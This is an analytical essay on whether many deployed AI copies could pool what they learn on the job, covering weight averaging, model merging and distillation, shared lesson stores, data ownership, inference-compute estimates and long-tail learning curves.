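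The main attraction of averaging the copies' updates is that the recordings can stay where they are. Averaging doesn't reduce the amount of data sent in this case. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so the updates from eight copies would be larger than the robots' whole day of recordings. A developer could send much less by training only a small set of extra weights.

### When two workplaces disagree

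Averaging goes wrong when copies learn contradictory things. Suppose an accounting model has a single weight, w, and rounds amounts to whole dollars with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). It starts at w = 0, so it rounds half the time. One firm wants its invoices rounded, and after a month of corrections its copy has reached w = 3 and rounds 95% of the time. Another firm wants exact figures, and its copy has reached w = −3 and rounds 5% of the time. If both firms sent the same number of invoices, the average is back at w = 0, and the combined model gets half of each firm's invoices wrong.

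If the first firm sent nine times as many invoices as the second, the weighted average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) = 2.4, and the model rounds 92% of the time. The first firm loses a little of what its copy had learned, while the second firm's model is worse than it was before anyone corrected it.

A real model has enough weights to follow both rules if it can tell which firm it is working for. The rounding rule can stay in that firm's notes, or in a small set of extra weights that the system adds only when a copy works there. The developer should pool knowledge that applies everywhere, such as the need to look for a client's rounding rule before writing an invoice.

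Averaging separates the two kinds of knowledge to some extent. If each copy's update consists of a common part, c, and a local part, aₖ, the average of N equally weighted updates is

c + (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)/N

Averaging what N copies have learned keeps the common part at full strength and shrinks each local part to 1/N of its size. A rare discovery shrinks as much as a local habit does. If one copy in 10,000 works out how to spot a new kind of invoice fraud, every firm could use the method, but averaging would reduce it to a ten-thousandth of its strength. To preserve it, the developer or the model would have to recognise it as generally useful and train on it deliberately. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, a review of research on agents that learn from each other, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) list what to share and when among the open questions.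 They also ask how one agent among millions could tell which knowledge is relevant to it.

Much of what people learn at work may be specific to their workplace. In December 2025, Patel described a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train an AI to do this. Patel replied that it wouldn't be worth building a separate training process for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. He thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs consists of such tasks.

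If he is right, pooling can't replace learning on the job. A copy with pooled learning would be like an experienced biologist on her first day in a new laboratory, who knows the field but not that laboratory's slides. That would still be enough for the breadth Patel's argument needs, as long as each copy could then pick up the local knowledge quickly. Cursor is similarly exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose ways of writing code differ from the average.

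### Merging and distilling specialists

If copies work for months in different occupations before the developer combines them, their weights will have moved a long way apart. Merging tries to combine such specialists in a single calculation, without further training. One common method, called task arithmetic, takes the difference between each specialist's weights and the starting weights, θ₀, and adds a scaled sum of these differences to the start:

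θ = θ₀ + λ Σₖ (θₖ − θ₀)

Each specialist has to send its weights only once. But the changes that improve one specialist can undo the changes that improve another, which *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls a see-saw effect.

The results at scale are mixed. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combined specialists from nine fields, using models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Larger models were easier to merge and needed fewer specialists to come close to the best achievable result. Five specialists gave about 85% of the benefit, and six gave about 90%. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation by proving that the gains from merging have an upper bound. The space of useful weight changes fills up, and beyond a certain number of models, adding more brings no significant improvement.

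Long training also makes merging harder. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), specialist image-recognition models trained for 2,048 steps averaged 90.0% accuracy on their own tasks, against 88.4% for those trained for 256. But with three common methods, merging the models with less training produced a model about 3% more accurate than merging those with more. This is a problem for the second premise, because the copies with the most to contribute would be those whose learning merged worst.

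Distillation avoids the problem by transferring behaviour instead of adding up weights. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compressed what a group of models knew into a single one. In the version that several developers now use, one model, the student, writes its own answers to exercises from each specialist's field. At every token, the specialist in that field gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the possible next tokens, and training reduces

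Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the specialist's. The sum is zero when the two agree. The student gets guidance on its own mistakes, whereas imitating finished answers would only show it situations that the specialist had got into. Both models need the same vocabulary for this, which is no obstacle when, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes, all the specialists come from one base model.

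*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on six specialists that had moved far from their common starting model. That model averaged 70.10 on tests of the six skills, and the specialists averaged 73.67 in their own fields. Merging recovered between 24% and 42% of the difference. Training on the specialists' finished answers recovered 11% to 24%, and a basic form of distillation on the student's own answers recovered 30%. The best earlier refinement recovered 80%, and the paper's own method recovered 97%. That method began with the average of all the models, chose exercises that a specialist could solve and the starting model couldn't, and gave every specialist equal influence. It also used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit the loss of earlier skills.

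That is strong support for the idea that one model can hold what several specialists learned. Some caution is needed, because the difference was under four points and most of the tests were internal to Kuaishou, the video company where several of the researchers work. On a second set of five specialists, the new method led the best earlier one by only 97.5% to 94.1%. But more than one laboratory has used the approach. Liang and colleagues cite reports of its use by DeepSeek and NVIDIA, and KAT-Coder's developers combined five specialists in this way.

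Patel's December essay reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that amounts to the same process on a vast scale. Agents would do jobs and bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind", which would distil all the agents in batches. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general core plus the knowledge for its own job.

The number of tokens needed depends on what counts as a specialist. Liang and colleagues used about 5,800 new exercises for each one, not counting repeats, with answers of around 3,000 tokens. If that held for larger numbers of specialists, distilling one from each of a thousand occupations would take some 17 billion tokens, a modest amount given that Cursor already collects billions in every cycle. Distilling one from each of a million workplaces would take 17 trillion. The hive mind could therefore probably learn from every occupation this way,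 but not from every workplace. It would also need exercises on which somebody can tell that the specialist did better than the student, and these are easier to find in programming than in diplomacy.

Success with five or six teachers also doesn't show that a thousand would work. Larger groups have succeeded mainly at simpler work. In 2023, USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, described a system called SKILL in which 102 agents each learned one image-recognition task, such as telling flower species apart, and then shared what they had learned. Each agent ended up able to do all 102 tasks, in less than a hundredth of the time a single agent would have needed. That is almost the largest speedup possible from dividing the work among 102 agents. But what an agent learns about flowers seldom contradicts what another learns about cars, and lessons from two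 firms' invoices can easily conflict.

### A shared bank of lessons

Copies can also share what they learn without changing their weights, by writing lessons to a common store that every copy can search. A lesson takes up a few kilobytes at most, people can read and delete it, and it can help a completely different model. But this method can't pass on skills that the copies can't put into words.

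In September 2026, *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues) tested such a store on tasks that combined text and images, such as reading documents and charts. Two small models maintained the store. One improved each lesson and picked out the part of an image that supported it, and the other sorted the lessons into a tree and combined related ones into general rules. The agents built their store from 1,000 questions and then tried 4,538 others once each. Their average score was 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than without a store, depending on the model and the software around it.

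The lessons also carried over between models. A store built with Qwen3.8-27B raised the average score of a different model, Gemma4-31B, by 3.2 points. Averaging weights could not do this, because the two models don't share a starting point.

Zeng and colleagues then had a second agent system revise and extend the store using another 1,000 questions, and returned it to the system that had built it. They did this in both directions with one pair of systems, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness. Codex's average rose from 53.5 to 55.7, and DeepSeek-Harness's from 53.4 to 56.6. Some of the gain may have come from the extra questions alone, since neither system was given another 1,000 questions to extend its own store.

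The second system's lessons sometimes did harm. On ParseBench, a test of document reading, Codex had the stronger record, but its score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek-Harness edited the store. DeepSeek-Harness rose from 52.3 to 65.9 there after Codex edited its store. A shared store can therefore pull a stronger system towards a weaker one's habits. Organising the lessons helped a lot. When the researchers kept Codex's lessons as a plain list instead of a tree, Codex scored 52.2 on ParseBench, below the 57.1 it scored with no lessons.

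### Who owns the experience

Every method of pooling takes information from the workplace, and much of the most valuable experience belongs to the developer's customers, who can refuse to let the developer train on it. A law firm's files, for example, contain its clients' secrets, and a hospital's contain its patients' records.

Federated averaging partly addresses this concern, because the records never leave the customer's machines. McMahan and colleagues designed it with phones in mind, where the useful data include everything a person types, even passwords. The phone sends only an update to the model, which the server can delete after using it. But an update can still reveal information. In a simple model that counts words, it shows exactly which words the user typed. Adding up many updates to a large neural network makes it harder, though not impossible, to recover one person's data.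 McMahan and colleagues suggest adding protections such as differential privacy, which uses noise to hide whether any one participant's data influenced the result.

That reply is not enough for a business. If the copy runs on the developer's computers, the records have to pass through them anyway. Many firms also care at least as much about their methods as about their records. Suppose a bank's copy finds a better way to detect fraud. Federated averaging could keep the bank's transactions private while passing the method to every competitor, since the update carries what the copy learned. Differential privacy applied to whole firms would protect the method, but only by ensuring that what a single bank knows has almost no effect on the shared model, so the rare discoveries that make pooling attractive would be lost first.

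The law faces a similar problem when people change jobs. An employee can generally take her skills to a competitor but not her former employer's trade secrets. For a pooled model, the distinction between skills and trade secrets doesn't match the one between general and local knowledge. Few firms would mind if others learned how they round their invoices, but that knowledge is useless elsewhere. A method of detecting fraud would work in every bank, so the bank that found it would want to keep it secret.

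Pooling what copies learn at different firms is likely to be easiest in work where firms have few secrets, such as bookkeeping and routine programming, and where a lower price might persuade them to share. It will be hardest in fields such as trading and drug development, where a firm's methods are much of its value. Such a firm might pay for a private version that learns from its own work and contributes nothing to the common model. A developer that couldn't get permission could enter the business itself and own whatever its copies learned, but it would first have to win customers.

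## How many copies the available computing power can run

The third premise requires enough inference capacity for very many copies to work in many different jobs. The number of copies a developer can run depends on how fast its chips calculate and how much calculation each copy needs.

### The basic calculation

For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition with every active weight. (Many designs use only some of their weights on a given token, and those are the active ones.) With N active weights, a token therefore takes about 2N operations. If a developer's chips perform C useful operations a second and each copy writes s tokens a second, then

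number of copies = C / (2N × s)

Suppose a developer has a million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 20% of that speed, or 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in total. A model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so the chips can produce a billion tokens a second. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the developer can run 20 million copies.

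*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that around September 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference, running at 5% to 30% of full speed. It also estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active weights. Together, these estimates give 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and Epoch settles on 19 trillion.

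Converting tokens into workers is harder. If people think at 380 words a minute, they produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI's output matched the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate applies only to tasks the model can already do.

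### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it. This follows from how much text a model trains on.

Training a model with N weights takes about 6N operations per token. Running the model forward to predict the token takes 2N, and working backward to calculate how each weight should change takes about 4N more. A developer that trains on D tokens in T seconds therefore needs machines that can do 6ND/T operations a second. Generating a token takes only the 2N forward operations, so after training the same machines can generate 3D/T tokens a second, whatever the size of the model.

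Suppose the model trains on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 3.9 million tokens a second. The same machines can generate tokens three times as fast as they can train on them, or about 11.6 million a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, they could run about 230,000 copies at once. In practice the number would be lower, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their top speed when serving users than when training.

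Developers also have many more chips than they train on at any one time. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts of computing for about two months. He thinks the company had roughly ten times that available and used most of it for research and serving customers. Amodei's figure of "millions" of copies is plausible for a whole fleet of that size, or for the larger training clusters Amodei expects by about 2027.

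### Memory and long reasoning

Memory often limits the number of copies more tightly than arithmetic, which is the limit the basic calculation uses. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single copy this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore run many copies in a batch, so that the chip can read the weights once for all of them. But each copy also needs its own memory to store results from its earlier tokens, so long sessions leave room for fewer copies.

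*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how many copies an imagined 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory could run. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes, and after some space for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain. That holds the stored results of 440 copies, at about 25 gigabytes each, if their sessions average 20,000 tokens. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. This is a ceiling, because by the basic calculation it would take all the arithmetic the chips could do, even with four-bit numbers.

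If the sessions averaged a million tokens, each copy would need fifty times as much memory, and only eight would fit on a chip. So a copy that kept months of work in its input, as some people hope, would be very expensive to run unless the model were designed to store much less for each token.

Running copies faster also reduces total output. Dean calculates that the same thousand chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each if every model were spread over ten chips and served only ten copies. Total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

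A chip can run so many copies mainly because they share one set of weights. If every workplace had its own fully retrained model, each copy would need its own 5 terabytes, and Dean's chip could hold three copies instead of 440. Notes and small sets of extra weights avoid this problem because the copies still share the large set. The third premise therefore limits the first. A developer can run millions of copies that differ slightly, but probably not millions that have each rewritten most of their weights on the job.

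Long reasoning reduces the amount of work the copies do, but not the number that can run. The illustrative 20 million copies generate 3.6 trillion tokens an hour. They match 36 million people working at once if an hour of human work takes them 100,000 tokens, or 3.6 million people if it takes a million.

### Supply in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and the company divided it about evenly between inference and research, including training. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that 30% to 50%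 of a laboratory's computing power goes to inference is consistent with that split, and Dylan Patel puts the usual share at 40%.

Epoch's figure of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents works out to about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could do the work of about 13 million people. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to each grow from about two gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than five at the end, and newer chips also do more calculation per watt. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples again and 40% of it goes to inference, it could do the work of about 40 million people. The number could easily be several times lower, because this estimate assumes that models are no larger than in 2025 and spend no more time thinking about each task.

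In his conversation with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt might support roughly a million AI white-collar workers, far fewer than the 13 million or so that Epoch's numbers imply. At that rate, two gigawatts of inference would support about two million workers.

Forty million AI workers would equal less than 1% of the world's working-age population, so no developer could staff the whole economy. But a model can learn every job without replacing everyone who does it. Forty million workers spread evenly over a thousand occupations would put 40,000 in each, and two million would still put 2,000 in each. The third premise is therefore already close to true as far as breadth is concerned, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

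However, the chips that would run these copies are already in use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. Supply was tight, and the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second. Dylan Patel says that computing normally costs $10 to $15 million a year per megawatt, but that SpaceX has charged $25 to $40 million for capacity it had already built.

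Because computing power is scarce, a developer whose model suddenly became able to learn on the job would have to take chips from its existing products or outbid other companies for more. It would probably put its limited number of copies to work first where customers pay most, such as in programming and finance. The model would then gain a lot of experience in a few occupations and very little in the rest.

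Research and inference use the same chips. Dylan Patel thinks the leading laboratories have already begun to move computing from inference to research, and expects them to continue even as inference becomes more profitable. *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will cut the share of its computing that serves outside customers from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. The amount serving customers would still grow from about 75,000 H100-equivalents to 2 million, because the company's total computing would grow faster than the share shrinks.

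OpenAI's computing power can't keep growing at the same rate for long. In 2025 it grew faster than the world's stock of AI computing, which roughly tripled, because OpenAI took a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's supply, growing fourfold every year would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

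Developers report running far fewer agents than their chips could support. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That is about 25 hours of agent work, equivalent to one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. Since Epoch puts the combined staff of all the frontier laboratories at around 10,000, OpenAI probably has thousands of research agents running at any moment. Most inference capacity serves customers, many of whom are only asking a chatbot questions.

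These agents are also expensive. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. For 25 hours of agent time, $600 comes to $24 an hour, and the true average is probably higher because of the heavy users. Epoch had estimated that GPT-5 would do an hour of human work for $1 to $10. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an agent may do more than an hour of human work in an hour and the prices include a large profit margin. Still, a company that spends this much on each agent uses far more computing per worker than the largest estimates of the number of copies assume.

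### Earlier estimates

People made calculations like these well before AI agents existed. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing that human-level AI would need. He assumed that an AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. The largest training runs are now closer to 10²⁷ operations. If each copy needed the same 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would be enough to run about 300,000 copies for a year, so Karnofsky's figure depends on a training run a thousand times larger than today's largest.

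In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected about 100 million human-equivalent AI researchers, possibly by 2027. He assumed a developer would have tens of millions of chips of the generation before the H100, and estimated from market prices that they could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If people think at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the output of about 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves enough for about 100 million.

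Token volume reached about a trillion an hour sooner than Aschenbrenner predicted. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was generating about 0.8 trillion tokens an hour in September 2025, and Google's models were processing nearly 1.5 trillion an hour that summer. But Aschenbrenner assumed that an hour of human work takes only 6,000 tokens, while GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million for each hour of human work on software tasks. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour would do the work of 1 to 10 million people, not 200 million.

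Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has held up better so far. In April 2025 he expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, which is close to Epoch's later estimate. For 2027 he projected 300,000 copies at the start of the year and 600,000 at the end, all doing AI research, using 6% of the leading company's computing power. In his summary he gives about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. These numbers are much lower than Aschenbrenner's, partly because Dean assumed a very large model and chose to run fewer, faster copies.

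### What the learning costs

All these estimates are for copies that work without learning. If the developer also trains the model on what the copies write, each token takes another 6N operations, three times as many as writing it took. If the illustrative developer trained its model once on everything its copies wrote, training would take three quarters of its operations, and the number of copies would fall from 20 million to 5 million.

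Learning takes less chip time than this suggests, because training uses chips more efficiently. Dean assumes that chips reach 30% to 40% of their top speed in training, but only about 10% when serving users. With those figures, learning from a token would take about as long as writing it, and the developer could keep around 10 million copies at work. But one pass over the new material is a minimum. Mixing in an equal amount of old material to prevent forgetting would double the chip time, and reinforcement learning with several attempts at each task would multiply it again.

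If a company of OpenAI's size in 2025 had trained GPT-5 on everything the model wrote, the training would have used 10²⁷ operations, as many as a frontier training run, every one to six months, depending on the model's size. Most of that computation would have gone to training on recipes, homework and routine code that the model could already write.

Developers therefore have to select which tokens to learn from. A developer that kept one token in a hundred would add only 3% to the operations its copies use. For the similar job of checking AI output for safety, Dean estimates that a model that costs a tenth as much to run could read half of all tokens for about 5% of the cost of serving them. A filter of this kind would be affordable, though a cheap model may miss valuable tokens.

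Pooling also helps here, because a lesson has to be learned only once for every copy to use it. Greenblatt calls this "learn once deploy many" and expects it to make up for some of the models' poor sample efficiency. Only local knowledge has to be learned again in each workplace.

### Computing for a human lifetime

In his June 2025 comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and noted that developers would soon be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations. One such run equals more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argued that if a model could learn as well as the best people do, with about as much computing as a brain uses, developers would already have enough computing power to produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. So models must either learn less than people do from each experience or need more computing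 to learn as much.

The lifetime figure is very uncertain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Epoch uses, 3 × 10²³ operations would cover only about ten years. At 10¹⁴ a second, Karnofsky's figure for a human-level AI, they would cover 95 years. The comparison also leaves out experience, which the copies would still have to gather at work.

Greenblatt warns that sample-efficient learning might take a lot of computing power, which matters more for the third premise than any of the memory limits. Each copy in the illustrative example uses 10¹³ operations a second, a hundredth of Epoch's figure for the brain. If learning the way a person does took the full 10¹⁵, the same chips would support 200,000 learners instead of 20 million. Spread over a thousand occupations, that is 200 in each. If their experience simply adds up, each group would gather forty years of it in about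 ten weeks, which would still fit Patel's description, "quite rapidly".

If each learner needed a hundred times more computing power again, there would be 2,000 learners, or two in each occupation, and each pair would need twenty years to gain the same forty years of experience between them. More chips would help, but even if the supply quadrupled every year, it would take more than three years to grow a hundredfold. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because no AI system yet learns a job as efficiently as a person, however much computing power it uses.

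## How much each additional copy adds

In December 2025, Patel raised an objection to his own argument. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot on the job, but the next thousand would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he suspected that returns would follow a power law in the number of copies. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of copies multiplies the result by the same factor, so each equal step of improvement takes more additional copies than the last.

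A reader replied that consulting might have few surprises, but that plenty of other jobs have many. He expected that in AI research and physical work, even the billionth copy would meet something important that all the others had missed. The fourth premise, that pooled experience keeps adding capability well beyond the level of an experienced worker, depends on how much of a job consists of rare situations.

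### Rare situations

Suppose we rank the situations that come up in a job from most common to rarest, and the frequency of the r-th is proportional to r^(−s), with s greater than 1. If s = 2, the tenth situation comes up a hundredth as often as the first. The closer s is to 1, the more of the work consists of rare situations. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow such a curve.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, works out how quickly a very simple learner would master such a job. It remembers every situation it has met and knows nothing about the others. If situation r has probability p_r, the chance that it has not come up in n observations is (1 − p_r)ⁿ. The share of the work that is still unfamiliar is therefore

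u(n) = Σᵣ p_r(1 − p_r)ⁿ

After n observations, the learner has probably met most situations with a probability above 1/n, which are those ranked up to about n^(1/s). The situations beyond that rank make up a share of the work proportional to (n^(1/s))^(−(s−1)), so u(n) falls roughly as

n^(−(1−1/s))

If s = 2, going from a thousand observations to a million cuts the unfamiliar share about 32-fold, from 2.8% to 0.09% with Hutter's approximate coefficients. If s = 1.1, the same increase cuts it less than twofold, from 63% to 34%.

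This gives an answer to Patel's question about the millionth copy. Suppose each copy deals with 40 situations a day, or about 10,000 a year, so a million copies make ten billion observations a year. If s = 2, any one copy has less than a 10% chance of meeting a situation during the year that no other copy has met. If s = 1.1, it meets more than a thousand such situations.

The same calculation gives the pooled model's lead over an experienced person. Someone who worked at that pace for forty years would see 400,000 situations. With s = 2, about one situation in 700 would still be unfamiliar to her, compared with one in 110,000 for the model after a single year. With s = 1.1, 36% of the work would still be unfamiliar to her and 15% to the model.

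Late copies may go on learning, but this helps the argument less than it seems to, because when a job has a very long tail of rare tasks, each new lesson applies to a tiny part of the work. Halving the unfamiliar share takes four times as much experience if s = 2, and about 2,000 times as much if s = 1.1. Patel's consultants are closer to the opposite case, where the millionth copy adds almost nothing because the model has already seen nearly everything. Some jobs may have no tail. If a clerk handles 1,000 equally common kinds of request, the unfamiliar share after n observations is about e^(−n/1000), which is less than 0.01% after 10,000 observations.

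Rare situations can also be important. An airline pilot may never lose both engines, but knowing what to do if it happens is worth a lot of training. In work like that, even a small reduction in the share of situations that are unfamiliar could be very valuable.

Hutter's learner is unrealistic partly because it needs only one example of each situation. A model that needed k examples would learn roughly as much from n observations as Hutter's learner does from n/k. If k is a million, as Patel estimates, a year of work by a million copies would teach the model about as much as one person learns in a year.

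But Hutter's learner also never generalises, whereas a person who understands why a firm rounds its invoices can often guess how it wants its receipts. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data generated by hidden rules at several levels, which a learner can work out instead of memorising cases. The error then follows an S-shaped curve, falling slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The number of examples needed to reach the steepest part grows as vmᴸ, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules for each symbol and L the number of levels. If v and m are both 10, this is on the order of 10,000 examples for three levels and a million for five. In a job with this structure, the first hundred thousand examples might improve performance only a little and the next million a great deal. Nobody has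 measured whether ordinary jobs are like this.

### When better copies bring more copies

The calculation so far takes the number of copies as given. In a deployment-driven explosion, that number would grow, because a more capable model would attract more customers, who would use more copies. Those copies would then gather more experience.

A small model illustrates this loop, though its numbers are not a forecast. Let capability grow as E^α, where E is the pooled experience, and let the number of copies at work grow as capability^β. Since experience accumulates in proportion to the number of copies,

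dE/dt = cE^(αβ)

where c sets the initial pace. If αβ is less than 1, experience grows polynomially, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If αβ equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If αβ is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In reality, the developer would run out of inference capacity first.

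The long-tail calculation suggests values for α. If capability means the average amount of work a model does between unfamiliar situations, it equals 1/u(n), which grows as n^(1−1/s). So α is 0.5 when s = 2 and about 0.09 when s = 1.1. The other exponent, β, measures how strongly demand responds to capability. With β = 2, doubling the model's capability quadruples the number of copies at work.

In this example, experience, capability and the number of copies all start at 1, and the model would double its experience in a year at its initial pace. The table shows the model's capability after ten years, first with no limit on the number of copies and then with a limit of 100 times the starting number. A developer that began with 400,000 copies would reach that limit at 40 million, the higher estimate above for OpenAI at the end of 2026.

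| α | β | αβ | Capability after ten years, no limit | Capability after ten years, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 148 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | infinite after two years | 29 |
| 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With α = 0.5 and β = 3, capability doubles in the first year and the number of copies rises eightfold. After 18 months, capability is 4 and there are 64 times as many copies as at the start. The developer reaches the limit a few weeks later. From then on, experience accumulates at a steady rate and capability rises only with the square root of experience. Whether the loop was exponential or explosive then makes little difference, with capability after ten years at 25 in the exponential case and 29 in the explosive case.

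Growth then depends on the supply of chips. If inference capacity quadrupled every year, experience would eventually quadruple every year too, and capability would grow by a factor of 4^α a year. Capability would double every year if α = 0.5, but grow only 13% a year if α = 0.09.

The long tail therefore weakens the argument again. With s = 2, the loop runs away if β is above 2. With s = 1.1, β would have to be above 11, meaning that a 10% improvement in the model would nearly triple the number of copies at work. This might happen briefly, when a model first becomes cheaper than the people it competes with, but it is hard to imagine it lasting.

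### What user data has done for search engines

Search engines have pooled data from their users for decades. When people enter a query and click on a result, the engine uses those clicks to choose which page to show the next person. Many queries are also rare, which makes search a useful test in the dispute over how much each additional copy adds.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same queries using different amounts of its data on past searches, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality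 was much lower but was still rising at 100%.

This supports the reader's view that much ordinary work can lie in the tail. The experiment probably also understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm for each smaller amount. But Cliqz was small, and a query it saw once a week might be common at Google, so the experiment can't show how long the improvement would have continued.

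*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026) uses data from a much larger engine, Microsoft's Bing. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of in the previous year and estimated how often users clicked on the top result as searches for each term accumulated. To separate the effect of data from changes in who was searching, they counted only improvements that came from a change in the top result. The click rate rose by about half a percentage point each time the number of searches doubled. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's average click rate would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

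Logarithmic growth is slower than any power law, so on this evidence α would shrink toward zero as experience grew. There is some reason to expect better from AI workers, because a month of work on a client's accounts could teach a model much more than a click teaches a search engine. The estimate also treats each query mostly separately, although allowing for learning across queries gave similar results.

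The study also has evidence on β. Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Bing, and used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results for part of this group. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the researchers simulated the whole loop from data to quality to market share, giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9%. They call this simulation speculative because it needs strong assumptions.

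β should be much higher for AI workers than for search engines. Search is free, and many people stay with their browser's default engine. A company that pays for an AI accountant has a reason to notice its mistakes, and to hire more copies when it makes fewer. So the search evidence raises more concern about α than about β.

### Driving, factories and robots

Learning to drive is closer to learning a job than learning to rank web pages is. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recorded human driving. Each model used a camera image, the car's current motion and the intended manoeuvre to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. The researchers measured error as the distance between the predicted end point and where the human driver had gone. The error fell towards a floor as the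 hours of training data increased, and each doubling cut the part above the floor by roughly a quarter (a power law with an exponent of about −0.4).

The error had a high floor, at about 54% of its level with 16 hours of data. Naumann and colleagues estimate that after 8,192 hours, a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7% from there. These forecasts are probably optimistic, since an earlier fit predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

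However, the floor was partly due to the model's size. When Naumann and colleagues roughly doubled the image-processing network, the model reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than before. If this carries over to AI workers, a developer would have to enlarge its model to keep benefiting from pooled experience, and could then afford fewer copies.

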